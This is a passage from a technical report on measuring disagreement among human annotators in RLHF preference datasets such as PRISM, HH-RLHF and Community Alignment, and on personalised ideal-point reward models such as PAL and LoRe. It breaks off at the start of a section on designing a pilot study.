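Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items, rewording them and reversing the order of the two answers, then comparing each annotator's responses. A tie option would also help. They also suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight, which is risky. In PluriHarms, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. But someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 can hardly be inconsistent by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can.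 The filter may therefore hide a real difference of opinion by removing lenient annotators along with careless ones.

### Changes in the rater's state

A person's judgements can also shift with mood, strain or attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift. They focus mainly on annotators who work under stress or read distressing material and may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, but their framework applies equally to fatigue.

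Suppose a share f of labels comes from people in a shifted state, which raises their probability of choosing a comforting answer by δ. The pooled probability is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the probability without the shift. If f is 20% and δ is 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, which adds about 0.12 points to the answer's lead in a Bradley–Terry model. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the error. Raters who share a workplace and a schedule may also shift together, so that a thousand of them provide much less independent evidence than a thousand separate people would. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are worth about 48.

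Such shifts can look like a difference between groups. If one team labels in the morning and another at the end of a night shift, a latent-class analysis may find two kinds of rater when only their working conditions differ. A shift in preferences that affects everyone can instead raise agreement and make a panel look more united than it is. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, change after distressing prompts or move at the same time across raters. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no rater data, and most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation rather than preference labelling.

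Three of the seven story readers reported fatigue. One said it would have changed their answers, and two said it might have. The researchers checked that reading times stayed steady, but a tired reader can keep the same pace while paying less attention to, say, narrative complexity. The split-half test can help detect such effects if the analyst divides the pairs by date as well as at random. Random halves both contain pairs from the same sessions, so a passing mood could make a reader's judgments similar in both. If that similarity disappears when the halves come from different days, the readers probably differed because of their state at the time.

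## What large preference datasets reveal about differences among annotators

The seven story readers each judged 60 pairs. Developers train chatbots on datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, enough for an analyst to discover which qualities annotators respond to without choosing them in advance. Such datasets are less suited to showing whether annotators differ, because most people contribute only a few dozen comparisons and often judge answers that nobody else sees.

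### Turning pairs of answers into readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for this, which they call WIMHF. They applied it to seven datasets, including LM Arena, PRISM, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Meta's Community Alignment, and a collection of Reddit comments in which upvotes stand in for choices. The method works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The analyst subtracts answer B's list from answer A's.
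2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this difference into 32 scores, sets all but about four of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the difference from the rest. With so few scores per pair, it has to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as the use of emojis. A positive score means that A has more of the feature, and a negative one that B does.
3. A language model reads five pairs with high scores on a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to mark which answer has more of the feature in 300 other pairs. The analyst keeps the feature only if the marks correlate with the scores.
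4. A logistic regression relates each feature to the annotators' choices:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the pair's score on the feature, β is the feature's weight and ℓ is the difference in length, which the analyst includes because annotators often favour longer answers.

The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices, so they resemble a map of similarities, and the fourth step adds preferences to it. But the embedding model, not the annotators, determines which answers count as different. Movva and colleagues doubt that embeddings record whether an answer is correct, and they removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths problems. The method therefore can't identify an annotator who ignores accuracy.

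The number of features is also partly the analyst's choice, like the number of dimensions in MDS. In Community Alignment, the autoencoder found 24 distinct features with 32 scores and 72 with 128. Across the seven datasets, however, using 128 scores did not improve predictions.

### How much of the choices the features predict

Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured predictive accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which A won than to one in which B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

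| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The headline figure of 67% is the average of these five shares, so it excludes the other two datasets. It also obscures a poor result for HH-RLHF, where the reward model evidently relies on something that the readable features don't capture.

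A high share doesn't mean that annotators agree. Neither model knows who made a choice, so both miss opposed tastes that cancel out.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LM Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LM Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM annotators disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. The datasets also conflict on safety. Engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points in HH-RLHF, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points on LM Arena.

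Differences between the choices of Reddit users and PRISM annotators don't by themselves show that they are different kinds of people. The choices in a dataset also depend on its prompts and the answers available, and which answer people prefer depends partly on what the researchers asked them to judge.

Two datasets can show opposite preferences just because their prompts differ. Suppose all annotators have the same taste, and an answer with a joke wins 60% of the time on light subjects and 35% on serious ones. In a dataset with 80% light prompts, answers with jokes win 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55% of the time. With 20% light prompts, they win 40%. PRISM encouraged annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where few people want a joke.

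The answers also differ between datasets. Reddit's jokes come from people, while PRISM's come from 21 language models, which may be less funny. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but PRISM's answers vary mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's vary more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the datasets' creators generated the answers.

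An analyst could easily mistake an effect of the prompts for a difference in values. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these answers because they emphasised sustainability when the user had asked for something else. Someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got a lecture on renting and thrift shopping, and someone who wanted to build a website got advice on renewable-energy hosting.

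The conflict over refusals may have a similar cause. Arena visitors write their own requests and presumably want them fulfilled, whereas a paid annotator has less reason to mind a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena labels in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The original voters had chosen the unsafe answers quite consistently, so reversing their labels overrules a preference rather than removing noise.

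Only a test that gives both groups the same prompts, answers and instructions could show that the annotators themselves differ. The same is true of expert and lay readers of fiction.

### How annotators rank principles

An annotator who must choose between a helpful answer and a harmless one has to decide which principle matters more. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such priorities from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", they had GPT-4o label which answer in each pair followed the principle better, or label neither as better.

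In 15% to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. Buyl and colleagues used these conflicts to give each principle c a priority w(c):

P(label sides with c over c′) = σ(w(c) − w(c′))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with principles as the competitors. If two principles conflict in 200 pairs and the labels agree with the first in 150 of them, the first principle's priority is higher by log(150/50), or about 1.1 points. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every conflict. The principles with the highest priority were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, as expected in comparisons about harmlessness.

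In other pairs, at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. Annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of such pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too harsh. Some may be careless, but in others the annotator may have valued a quality outside the 21 principles, such as clear formatting, or disagreed with GPT-4o about what a principle requires. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus in HH-RLHF, in 15.6% and 9.3% of the cases where they had a preference.

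PKU-SafeRLHF allows a cleaner comparison than the one between Reddit and PRISM, because it has separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. Ranking the principles by the helpfulness labels instead of the overall ones reversed the order of about 26% of all pairs of principles, and ranking them by the safety labels reversed 32%. Since the prompts and answers were the same, changing the question annotators were asked was apparently enough to change which principles they prioritized.

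These rankings don't show how individual annotators differ, because the analysis treats all the labels in a dataset as if one annotator gave them. For example, helpfulness and caution could appear to have equal priority when some annotators always favour one and others always favour the other. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators but doesn't record who gave which label, so nobody can check for such a split.

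### What a dataset cannot measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between paired answers, and the preferences that annotators express, which are the features that predict their choices. If a quality never differs between paired answers, researchers can't learn whether annotators care about it, even from a full record of who chose what.

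In an invented example, Priya likes formal answers and Jonas dislikes them, with weights of 2 and −2. Both also like clear answers, with a weight of 1. The chance that either of them chooses A is

P(A chosen) = σ(w_f × difference in formality + w_c × difference in clarity)

| Pair | Difference in formality | Difference in clarity | Priya chooses A | Jonas chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
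| 2 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% |

In the first three pairs, both answers are equally formal. The weight on formality is multiplied by 0, so a weight of 2, −2 or 200 makes the observed choices equally probable. No method can recover it from these choices, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. Priya and Jonas look identical until they see the fourth pair. (Scores for single answers could reveal the difference, provided that formality varies from one pair to another.)

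More often, a quality differs in only a few pairs. When answers differ by one unit of formality in m pairs and not at all in the rest, the standard error of an annotator's weight on formality is at least about 2/√m. If someone judges 64 pairs and only four differ in formality, the standard error is at least about 1, which is as large as the gap in weight between an annotator who is indifferent to formality and one who chooses the more formal answer 73% of the time. If all 64 pairs differed, the standard error could fall to about 0.25.

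*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example from the English part of Community Alignment. Of 9,432 comparisons, 67.8% had answers that were equally agreeable towards the user, so fewer than a third contain any information about whether annotators prefer agreeable answers. Annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of all comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%. This near-tie could mean that annotators don't care about agreeableness, or that some want it and others dislike it.

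### Widening the range of answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, designed the Community Alignment dataset to address this problem. They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's ordinary answer. The researchers had curated the other three so that two took opposite sides on some dimension of values and one was balanced.

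The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each answer was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension, and a person's score on that dimension was the average for the answers they chose. In every country, scores were most common near the middle of both dimensions, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

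Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. That figure shows which way the models lean but doesn't measure how well any model suits a particular person.

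The people's scores should also contain more chance variation than the models' scores, because each model's score covers all the prompts, three times as many as a person saw. Someone who saw about seven prompts on a dimension and picked among the three curated answers at random would typically score within 0.15 of the balanced position, so some of the spread between people would appear even if they all had the same values.

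Sets of four answers, the most that annotators usually see, give better evidence of the models' narrow range. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If each answer has probability q of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, so 15% implies that q is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

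Their solution, negatively correlated sampling, makes an answer less likely when the set already contains a similar one. In practice, they asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose which answers to PRISM's prompts better fitted a given value. Models fine-tuned on independently generated answers barely moved towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated answers beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The test shows that the independently generated answers were too alike. But GPT-4o's labels were more consistent than people's, so differences among human annotators may be harder to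 learn.

Asking for diverse values also has drawbacks. It probably produced the irrelevant remarks about sustainability, which make the answers differ without helping us learn much about anyone's values. And because all the answers in a set come from one model, the wider range of values comes with less variation in style than in PRISM.

### Weights for individual annotators

Zhang and colleagues used the new method to collect Community Alignment from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. It has much more data per person than the older datasets:

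| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

This allowed Movva and colleagues to replace the single weight β for each feature with a separate weight for each annotator. They assumed these weights follow a bell curve and estimated its mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much annotators differ after accounting for the error in each person's estimated weight, so it should exclude ordinary noise.

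| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Implied share of annotators with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Plain prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

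(The last column is an original calculation from the rounded figures. Movva and colleagues give 18% for the first row.)

Nearly all annotators like direct suggestions, so they differ mostly in how much weight they give them. On prose and lists, annotators also differ in direction, and almost a fifth appear to prefer what the majority dislikes. That share depends on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve, which always places some annotators on the opposite side of zero from the majority. It doesn't show that annotators who love prose form a separate group.

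When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two halves, the features ranked similarly by divisiveness in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This shows that the same features divide different groups of people, but to show that any one person's weights are stable, the analyst has to predict that person's later choices.

They did this for the most divisive feature, prose versus lists. They fitted a common model to the less active annotators, then used one to 16 conversations from each of the more active ones to adjust that person's weight for prose. The adjustment pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. If an annotator's own choices suggest a weight of 0.50 but the estimate has a standard error of 0.42, as large as the spread between annotators, the adjusted weight is 0.07, halfway between 0.50 and the average of −0.37. With 16 conversations, the AUC on the annotators' remaining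 conversations rose by up to 1.1%. When few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most in format helped.

The gain is small but statistically significant, so at least some annotators have a preference that carries over from one conversation to the next. The gain is also a lower bound, because Movva and colleagues adjusted only one weight, for a formatting feature present in 16% of pairs. They limited the adjustment this way because they consider personalising formatting less risky than personalising political content.

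The prompts, rather than taste, could still explain these differences. Annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, and someone who keeps asking for stories will choose prose more often than someone who asks for travel plans. The 2,582 shared prompts would be a better test, since annotators judged the same answers to them.

### How much background explains

PRISM (2024) made it possible to study annotators' backgrounds on a large scale. It records details such as each annotator's age, gender, education, employment, religion and ethnicity. According to *MixDPO* (2026), it also distinguishes ordinary conversations from ones about values or controversial subjects. But each person wrote their own prompts, and nobody else judged the answers. If religious annotators prefer different kinds of answers than other annotators do, they may have different tastes or may only have asked about different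 things. *Drift* (2025) adds that the recorded profiles may not match the preferences people used while annotating, and that no annotator contributed more than 50 examples.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) avoids the problem of different prompts by analysing the values that PRISM participants said they wanted from AI. Its regressions select the background categories that best predict each value and then test those categories on the same data, which makes chance patterns look more significant than they are. People may also choose answers that don't match their stated values.

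Movva and colleagues found firmer evidence of differences among annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. They tested whether letting a feature's weight vary with country, age, gender, education or politics improved predictions. After correcting for the number of features, they found 17 significant combinations of a feature and a background variable. Whether annotators preferred prose or lists was related to their age, gender and education. Politics was related to how they weighted sustainability and, most clearly of all, cultural and spiritual reflections (p ≈ 10⁻¹³). The analysis covered only English prompts, so the results for country probably rest on few annotators from France, Italy and Brazil.

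A tiny p-value shows that groups differ on average, but with this much data even a slight difference can produce one. About 79,000 of the dataset's comparisons are in English. If the analysis used all of them and the annotators formed two equally large political camps, this p-value would mean that the camps' average weights differ by roughly 0.1. Individual weights for the same feature have a standard deviation of 0.21, so politics would account for only about 6% of the variance between annotators, or 12% if the analysis used half as many comparisons. The true share could be lower, because the test treats all of one person's choices as independent and so overstates the evidence. This is the most significant of the 17 results, so background probably explains little of the difference between these annotators.

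*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) similarly found that people's reported attributes explained little of the variation in their ratings of faces and photographs. In one set of face ratings, the largest difference between raters was whether they preferred male or female faces, yet this preference was about equally strong in the two largest groups defined by gender and sexual orientation. One apparent link with background almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for how consistently each person rated. An analyst who finds that older and younger annotators differ should therefore check whether one group was simply less careful.

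For AI outputs, the most direct way to test how well background explains annotators' differences is to compare three sets of predictions for the same held-out choices. The first uses one set of weights for everybody, the second a set for each background group, and the third a set for each annotator. If group weights did nearly as well as individual ones, a developer could adapt a chatbot to people's backgrounds. If group weights did little better than common ones, the developer would have to learn each user's preferences from that user's own choices.

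## Reward models that give each annotator an ideal point

A weight on a feature can only represent a preference for more or less of it, even if the weight is estimated separately for each annotator. But many people want a particular amount. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model for such preferences that places people and items on the same map. Each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two items is nearer to it. Some developers of reward models have recently adopted the idea.

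### Three answers on a line

Suppose annotators compare answers of 100, 250 and 400 words and care only about length. Someone's choice between the 100-word and 250-word answers depends on which side of the midpoint, 175, their ideal length falls. The other two midpoints are 250 and 325. Together the three midpoints divide annotators into four groups:

| Ideal length | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
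| Below 175 words | 100, 250, 400 |
| 175 to 250 | 250, 100, 400 |
| 250 to 325 | 250, 400, 100 |
| Above 325 | 400, 250, 100 |

Folding the line at an annotator's ideal point puts the answers in that annotator's order of preference. Coombs started with many people's rankings and recovered the line from them, so the method is called unfolding.

Three answers have six possible rankings. The two missing from the table both put the 250-word answer last. No ideal length can produce these rankings if annotators judge only by length, because the 250-word answer is always nearer to the ideal than one of the other two. An annotator who ranks it last may be judging by another dimension, such as accuracy if that answer contains an error. She may also have made a mistake, or she may like both quick answers and thorough ones but nothing in between.

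The test becomes stricter with more answers. With n answers there are at most n(n − 1)/2 midpoints, and so at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings that pass. For five answers, that is 11 of 120 rankings, so someone ranking at random would pass only 9% of the time, compared with 67% for three answers. But a single slip can make a careful annotator fail, and someone who judges by a quality unrelated to length will fail about as often as someone who answers at random. To tell these two apart, a researcher has to ask them to rank the same answers again.

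### Why a weight on length is not enough

The three answers are 1, 2.5 and 4 hundred words long. A linear weight b on length scores them b, 2.5b and 4b. No value of b puts the middle answer above both of the others, so the model cannot represent someone who likes 250 words best.

An ideal point at a gives an answer of length x the score

−(x − a)² = 2ax − x² − a²

The last term is the same for every answer, so it drops out of comparisons. The model therefore keeps a personal weight on length, 2a, and adds a single term, −x², that all annotators share. For an ideal length of 250 words, these two terms give scores of 4, 6.25 and 4, so the middle answer wins. For an ideal of 2,000 words, the scores are 39, 93.75 and 144, which lie almost on a straight line, so a linear weight is in effect an ideal point far outside the range of the answers.

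### How PAL learns the map

Length is easy to measure, but a developer seldom knows in advance which qualities matter. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, therefore learn the map and the ideal points together from preference labels:

1. An existing language or image model turns each prompt and output into an embedding.
2. A small neural network converts the embeddings into positions on a new map, on which distances should reflect how people judge. All annotators share this map.
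3. The model also learns K prototype ideal points, p₁ to p_K. Annotator i's own ideal point is a weighted average of them, a(i) = Σₖ w(i, k) × pₖ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The probability that annotator i prefers A to B is h(dist²(B, a(i)) − dist²(A, a(i))), where h is an S-shaped function such as the one in Bradley–Terry.

Training starts from random prototypes and weights. At each step, the program takes a batch of comparisons, computes the ideal points of the annotators involved, and adjusts the map, prototypes and weights so that chosen outputs lie nearer to those points than rejected ones. For a new annotator, it keeps the map and prototypes fixed and estimates only the K weights.

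With prototypes at 100 and 500 words, for example, an annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 500 = 200 words. Unlike a latent class, a prototype doesn't have to describe any actual person. No mixture of these two prototypes can produce an ideal of 600 words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot represent people outside the range of its prototypes.

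A variant, PAL-B, lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures closeness by angle. It suits an annotator who prefers 50-word answers to factual questions and 800-word answers to philosophical ones.

Unlike INDSCAL, PAL does not let annotators weight the dimensions of the shared map differently, so two annotators with the same ideal point must make the same choices apart from chance. Suppose that both want 250 words and moderate warmth, but one minds a wrong length more and the other minds a wrong tone more. PAL can only approximate this difference by giving them different ideal points.

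### Planted differences and real ones

The same research group published a revised version, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*. The two versions together include one test on the choices of real workers and two on differences that researchers had built into the data:

| Data | Source of the differences | Accuracy with one shared preference | Accuracy with PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinted images (Pick-a-Filter) | Researchers assigned each user a taste for red or blue | 75.4% | 95.2% |
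| Reddit summaries, artificial labels | A rule under which most users prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| Reddit summaries, original labels | The workers' own judgements | 59.3% | 59.7% |

PAL can evidently find large differences among annotators when they exist. The last row, which compares one prototype with five, shows little sign that the Reddit workers differed. On another version of the same data, overall accuracy stayed between 61.2% and 61.5% with anywhere from one to ten prototypes.

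Even the 0.4-point gain in the last row may have little to do with individual tastes. Accuracy also rose by about 0.25 points for workers who were not in the training data. The model gave all of these workers the same average ideal point, so it could not have adapted to each one's tastes. Much of the gain probably comes from the greater flexibility of a model with five prototypes.

Chen and colleagues blame the way researchers collect labels. The workers who labelled the Reddit data followed a rubric, and the researchers dismissed those who did not meet their standards. In Pick-a-Pic, the image dataset behind Pick-a-Filter, annotators disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 pairs that more than one person labelled. PAL scored 70.0% on Pick-a-Pic, against 68.0% for the best earlier model, but with so little disagreement, this advantage can hardly come from modelling different tastes.

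The rubric plausibly explains the flat result, but a weak map could too. A larger reward model predicted the Reddit workers' choices 65.8% of the time, compared with 61% for PAL. If PAL's map leaves out much of what makes a summary good, it may also leave out what the workers disagree about.

The 2025 version reports 91.6% accuracy for new users in the artificial Reddit data after ten comparisons each, 36 points above an earlier personalised method. That method treats all new users alike, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of having ten answers from each user instead of none. The task was also easy, since ten answers are plenty to tell whether someone prefers long or short summaries.

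### From mixed positions to mixed scores

Many later models drop the ideal points and mix reward functions instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one of these, LoRe, which learns K basic reward functions V₁ to V_K and gives annotator i the reward

r(i, x) = Σₖ w(i, k) × Vₖ(x)

The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1. For the annotator with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on prototypes at 100 and 500 words, PAL averages the prototypes to get an ideal point of 200 words, while this method averages the squared distances from the prototypes. For answers of 100, 250 and 400 words, those averages are 40,000, 32,500 and 70,000. The squared distances from her ideal point are 10,000, 2,500 and 40,000. Each is smaller by exactly 30,000, so both methods predict the same choices. The match is exact as long as the map only stretches or rotates the embeddings, but PAL's neural network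 can also bend them.

LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so an annotator who dislikes warmth can't have a weight of −1 on a function that rewards warmth. To represent that annotator, the model needs another function that rewards coldness.

Nearly all these methods share structure between users because each user provides so little data, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a shared model on PRISM and one other dataset. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its AUC was 10% to 15% higher than that of a single pooled reward model, while separate models for each user did poorly. More recent methods aim to need even less data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) looks for starting weights that can be adapted to a new user with only a few answers, and *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses without labels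 or user identities.

The evidence that such models beat pooled ones is mixed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) cites studies that found a clear benefit and another in which pooled models often did as well or better. Tests that build in differences between users cannot settle the question, because they do not measure how much annotators differ when they choose freely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for instance, pairs an answer that follows a user's own rubric with one that violates it, which tests whether a reward model accounts for known differences.

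### How many comparisons each person must make

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, worked out how much data an ideal-point model needs when the map is unknown. They describe each item by d features and let the map stretch and rotate the feature space. The map then has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and each person's ideal point has d. With N people sharing one map, each must answer on average at least

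d + d(d + 1)/(2N)

comparisons. With ten features, one person alone needs 65 comparisons, but 100 people need only about 10.6 each. Almost all of that goes towards their own ideal points, because the cost of learning the map is spread over everyone. The items must be varied too, and ten features require at least 66 different items.

These are minimums for the ideal case where people report exactly how much nearer one item is than another. For ordinary, inconsistent choices, Canal and colleagues prove that the requirement grows in much the same way with d and N, but a developer cannot get a specific number from their result.

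Embeddings have far more than ten features; *PerSPL* uses 4,096. An unrestricted ideal point in that space would need at least 4,096 comparisons per person, while the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67. Prototypes can reduce the number needed. The 2025 version of PAL includes a proof that the number of comparisons per person need only grow with K, the number of prototypes. The proof assumes that the number of annotators is at least on the order of d², where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, that is about 17 million annotators. PAL may work well with far fewer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it for a dataset with a few thousand annotators.

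A model can also predict choices well without finding the true ideal points. Suppose annotators compare only 100-word and 400-word answers. Measured in hundreds of words, an ideal length of 200 words gives a difference in squared distance of 2² − 1² = 3, and an ideal length of 100 words gives 3² − 0² = 9. Shrinking the map so that squared distances count a third as much turns the 9 into 3, and both ideals then predict the same choices. Adding a 250-word answer would separate them, because only an annotator whose ideal is 200 words would prefer it to the 100-word answer. Canal and colleagues therefore prove separate results for prediction and recovery. Recovery requires sufficiently varied items and a known curve that relates distances to choice probabilities.

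They also tested the method on 48 people who had judged every pair of 37 colours, in both orders. A map learned from the choices predicted new choices much better than a standard colour space designed to match perceived differences. The learned map depended mostly on lightness, so lightness apparently counts for more in which colours people like than in how different two colours look to them.

A shared map did slightly better than a separate map for each person when there were fewer than 20 comparisons per person, but separate maps did better when there were many more. This suggests that the 48 people differed in how they weighted the colour dimensions as well as in their ideal colours. A shared map would miss the difference in weighting, and few preference datasets have enough comparisons per person to reveal it.

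### Annotators who are too alike

More annotators help only if they differ in the right ways. Kang studies models in which each user has a set of weights on shared features that the model must learn. Learning is as fast as possible only if the users' weights together cover every direction that could change which answer is best for some user.

If every annotator gives accuracy twice the weight of warmth, their choices depend only on 2 × accuracy + warmth, and a model can predict all of them without separating the two qualities. That model will fail for a new user who cares mainly about warmth. INDSCAL has the same limitation, since it can fix its axes only if raters weight them differently. A dataset from workers who all follow one rubric is therefore a poor basis for a personalised model, however large it is. Kang's proof assumes that the model is correct and that every user's best answer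 is clearly ahead of the rest, which real preferences often won't satisfy.

### Perfect maps that mean nothing

When annotators rate answers instead of comparing them, unfolding can fail by producing a map that fits perfectly but places every annotator about equally far from every answer. Busing, Groenen and Heiser (2005), in *Avoiding Degeneracy in Multidimensional Unfolding by Penalizing on the Coefficient of Variation*, report that this problem affects the method "in almost all circumstances".

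This can happen because analysts usually let the program rescale the ratings before it matches them to distances. Suppose the program may replace each rating r with c + b × r. If it sets b to 0, every rating becomes c, and it can put all the answers at one point and all the annotators on a circle of radius c around that point. The stress is then 0, but the map contains no information about anyone's preferences. Busing and colleagues show that fully degenerate maps arise only when the rescaling includes an intercept, which is c in this formula.

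An ordinary MDS map is less prone to this problem, because the data cover every pair of items and at most three points on a flat map can all be equally far apart. Unfolding data cover only the distances between annotators and answers, so the answers can all collapse into one point.

To avoid the degenerate map, Busing and colleagues penalise rescaled ratings that vary too little relative to their mean. The rescaled ratings on that map do not vary at all, so the penalty is very large. Busing says that PREFSCAL, the unfolding program in IBM's SPSS Statistics, uses this algorithm.

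PAL is less vulnerable to collapse because it learns from choices. If every output were equally far from an annotator's ideal point, the model would give each choice a probability of 50%, which is a poor fit to any annotator with real preferences. A milder collapse can still happen if several prototypes end up in nearly the same place or all annotators get similar weights. A model with ten prototypes may then represent only one or two distinct tastes, so a developer should check how far apart the annotators' ideal points are.

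### What a gain from several prototypes means

If several prototypes predict held-out choices better than one, annotators probably differ in some lasting way, because random errors do not carry over to new pairs. The Reddit results show why the larger model's extra flexibility must first be ruled out as the cause of the gain. A simple control is to shuffle the annotators' names, retrain the model and see whether the gain disappears.

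*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a similar control. It compares how accurately three rewards predict a user's held-out choices: one fitted to that user, one fitted to another user picked at random, and one fitted to all users. Suppose their accuracies are 66%, 62% and 67%. The 4-point gap between the first two would be evidence that users differ. But the paper also treats this gap as the gain from personalisation, which is misleading for a developer whose alternative is the reward fitted to all users. In this example, personalisation would lower accuracy by 1 point because one user's data are too few to estimate a real difference accurately.

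Neither control rules out the influence of prompts, since users who write their own prompts may differ only in what they ask for. A gain in accuracy also doesn't show which qualities the annotators disagree about. Naming the dimensions requires property fitting or a similar method, as it does on an ordinary MDS map. In the artificial Reddit data, the difference is known to be length because a rule based on length produced the labels. Real workers who made the same choices might have been judging by detail, which usually increases with length.

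The prototypes are not unique either. If annotators have ideal lengths of 200, 300 and 400 words, prototypes at 200 and 400 fit them as well as prototypes at 100 and 500. The 200-word annotator belongs entirely to one prototype in the first model but is a 75–25 mixture of both in the second, so it would be a mistake to describe the prototypes as two kinds of people.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people may share tastes because of similar demographics, education or culture, but their experiments do not test this explanation, and PAL learns only from user IDs and choices. A test is necessary because PAL can also separate users whose tastes are unrelated to their backgrounds. It did so in Pick-a-Filter, where the researchers themselves had assigned users a preference for red or blue.

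## How to measure divergence before labels are pooled

A small study before the main labelling can detect differences among annotators much better than models such as PAL, which rely on existing labels. Those labels often come from people who judged different outputs and judged each one only once. In a study, the developer can choose the outputs, give everyone the same ones and ask people to repeat some of their judgements. Suppose a company plans to pool labels from nurses and patients for a chatbot that answers medical questions, but suspects that nurses care mostly about accuracy and patients mostly about warmth.

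### Choosing the outputs and the people

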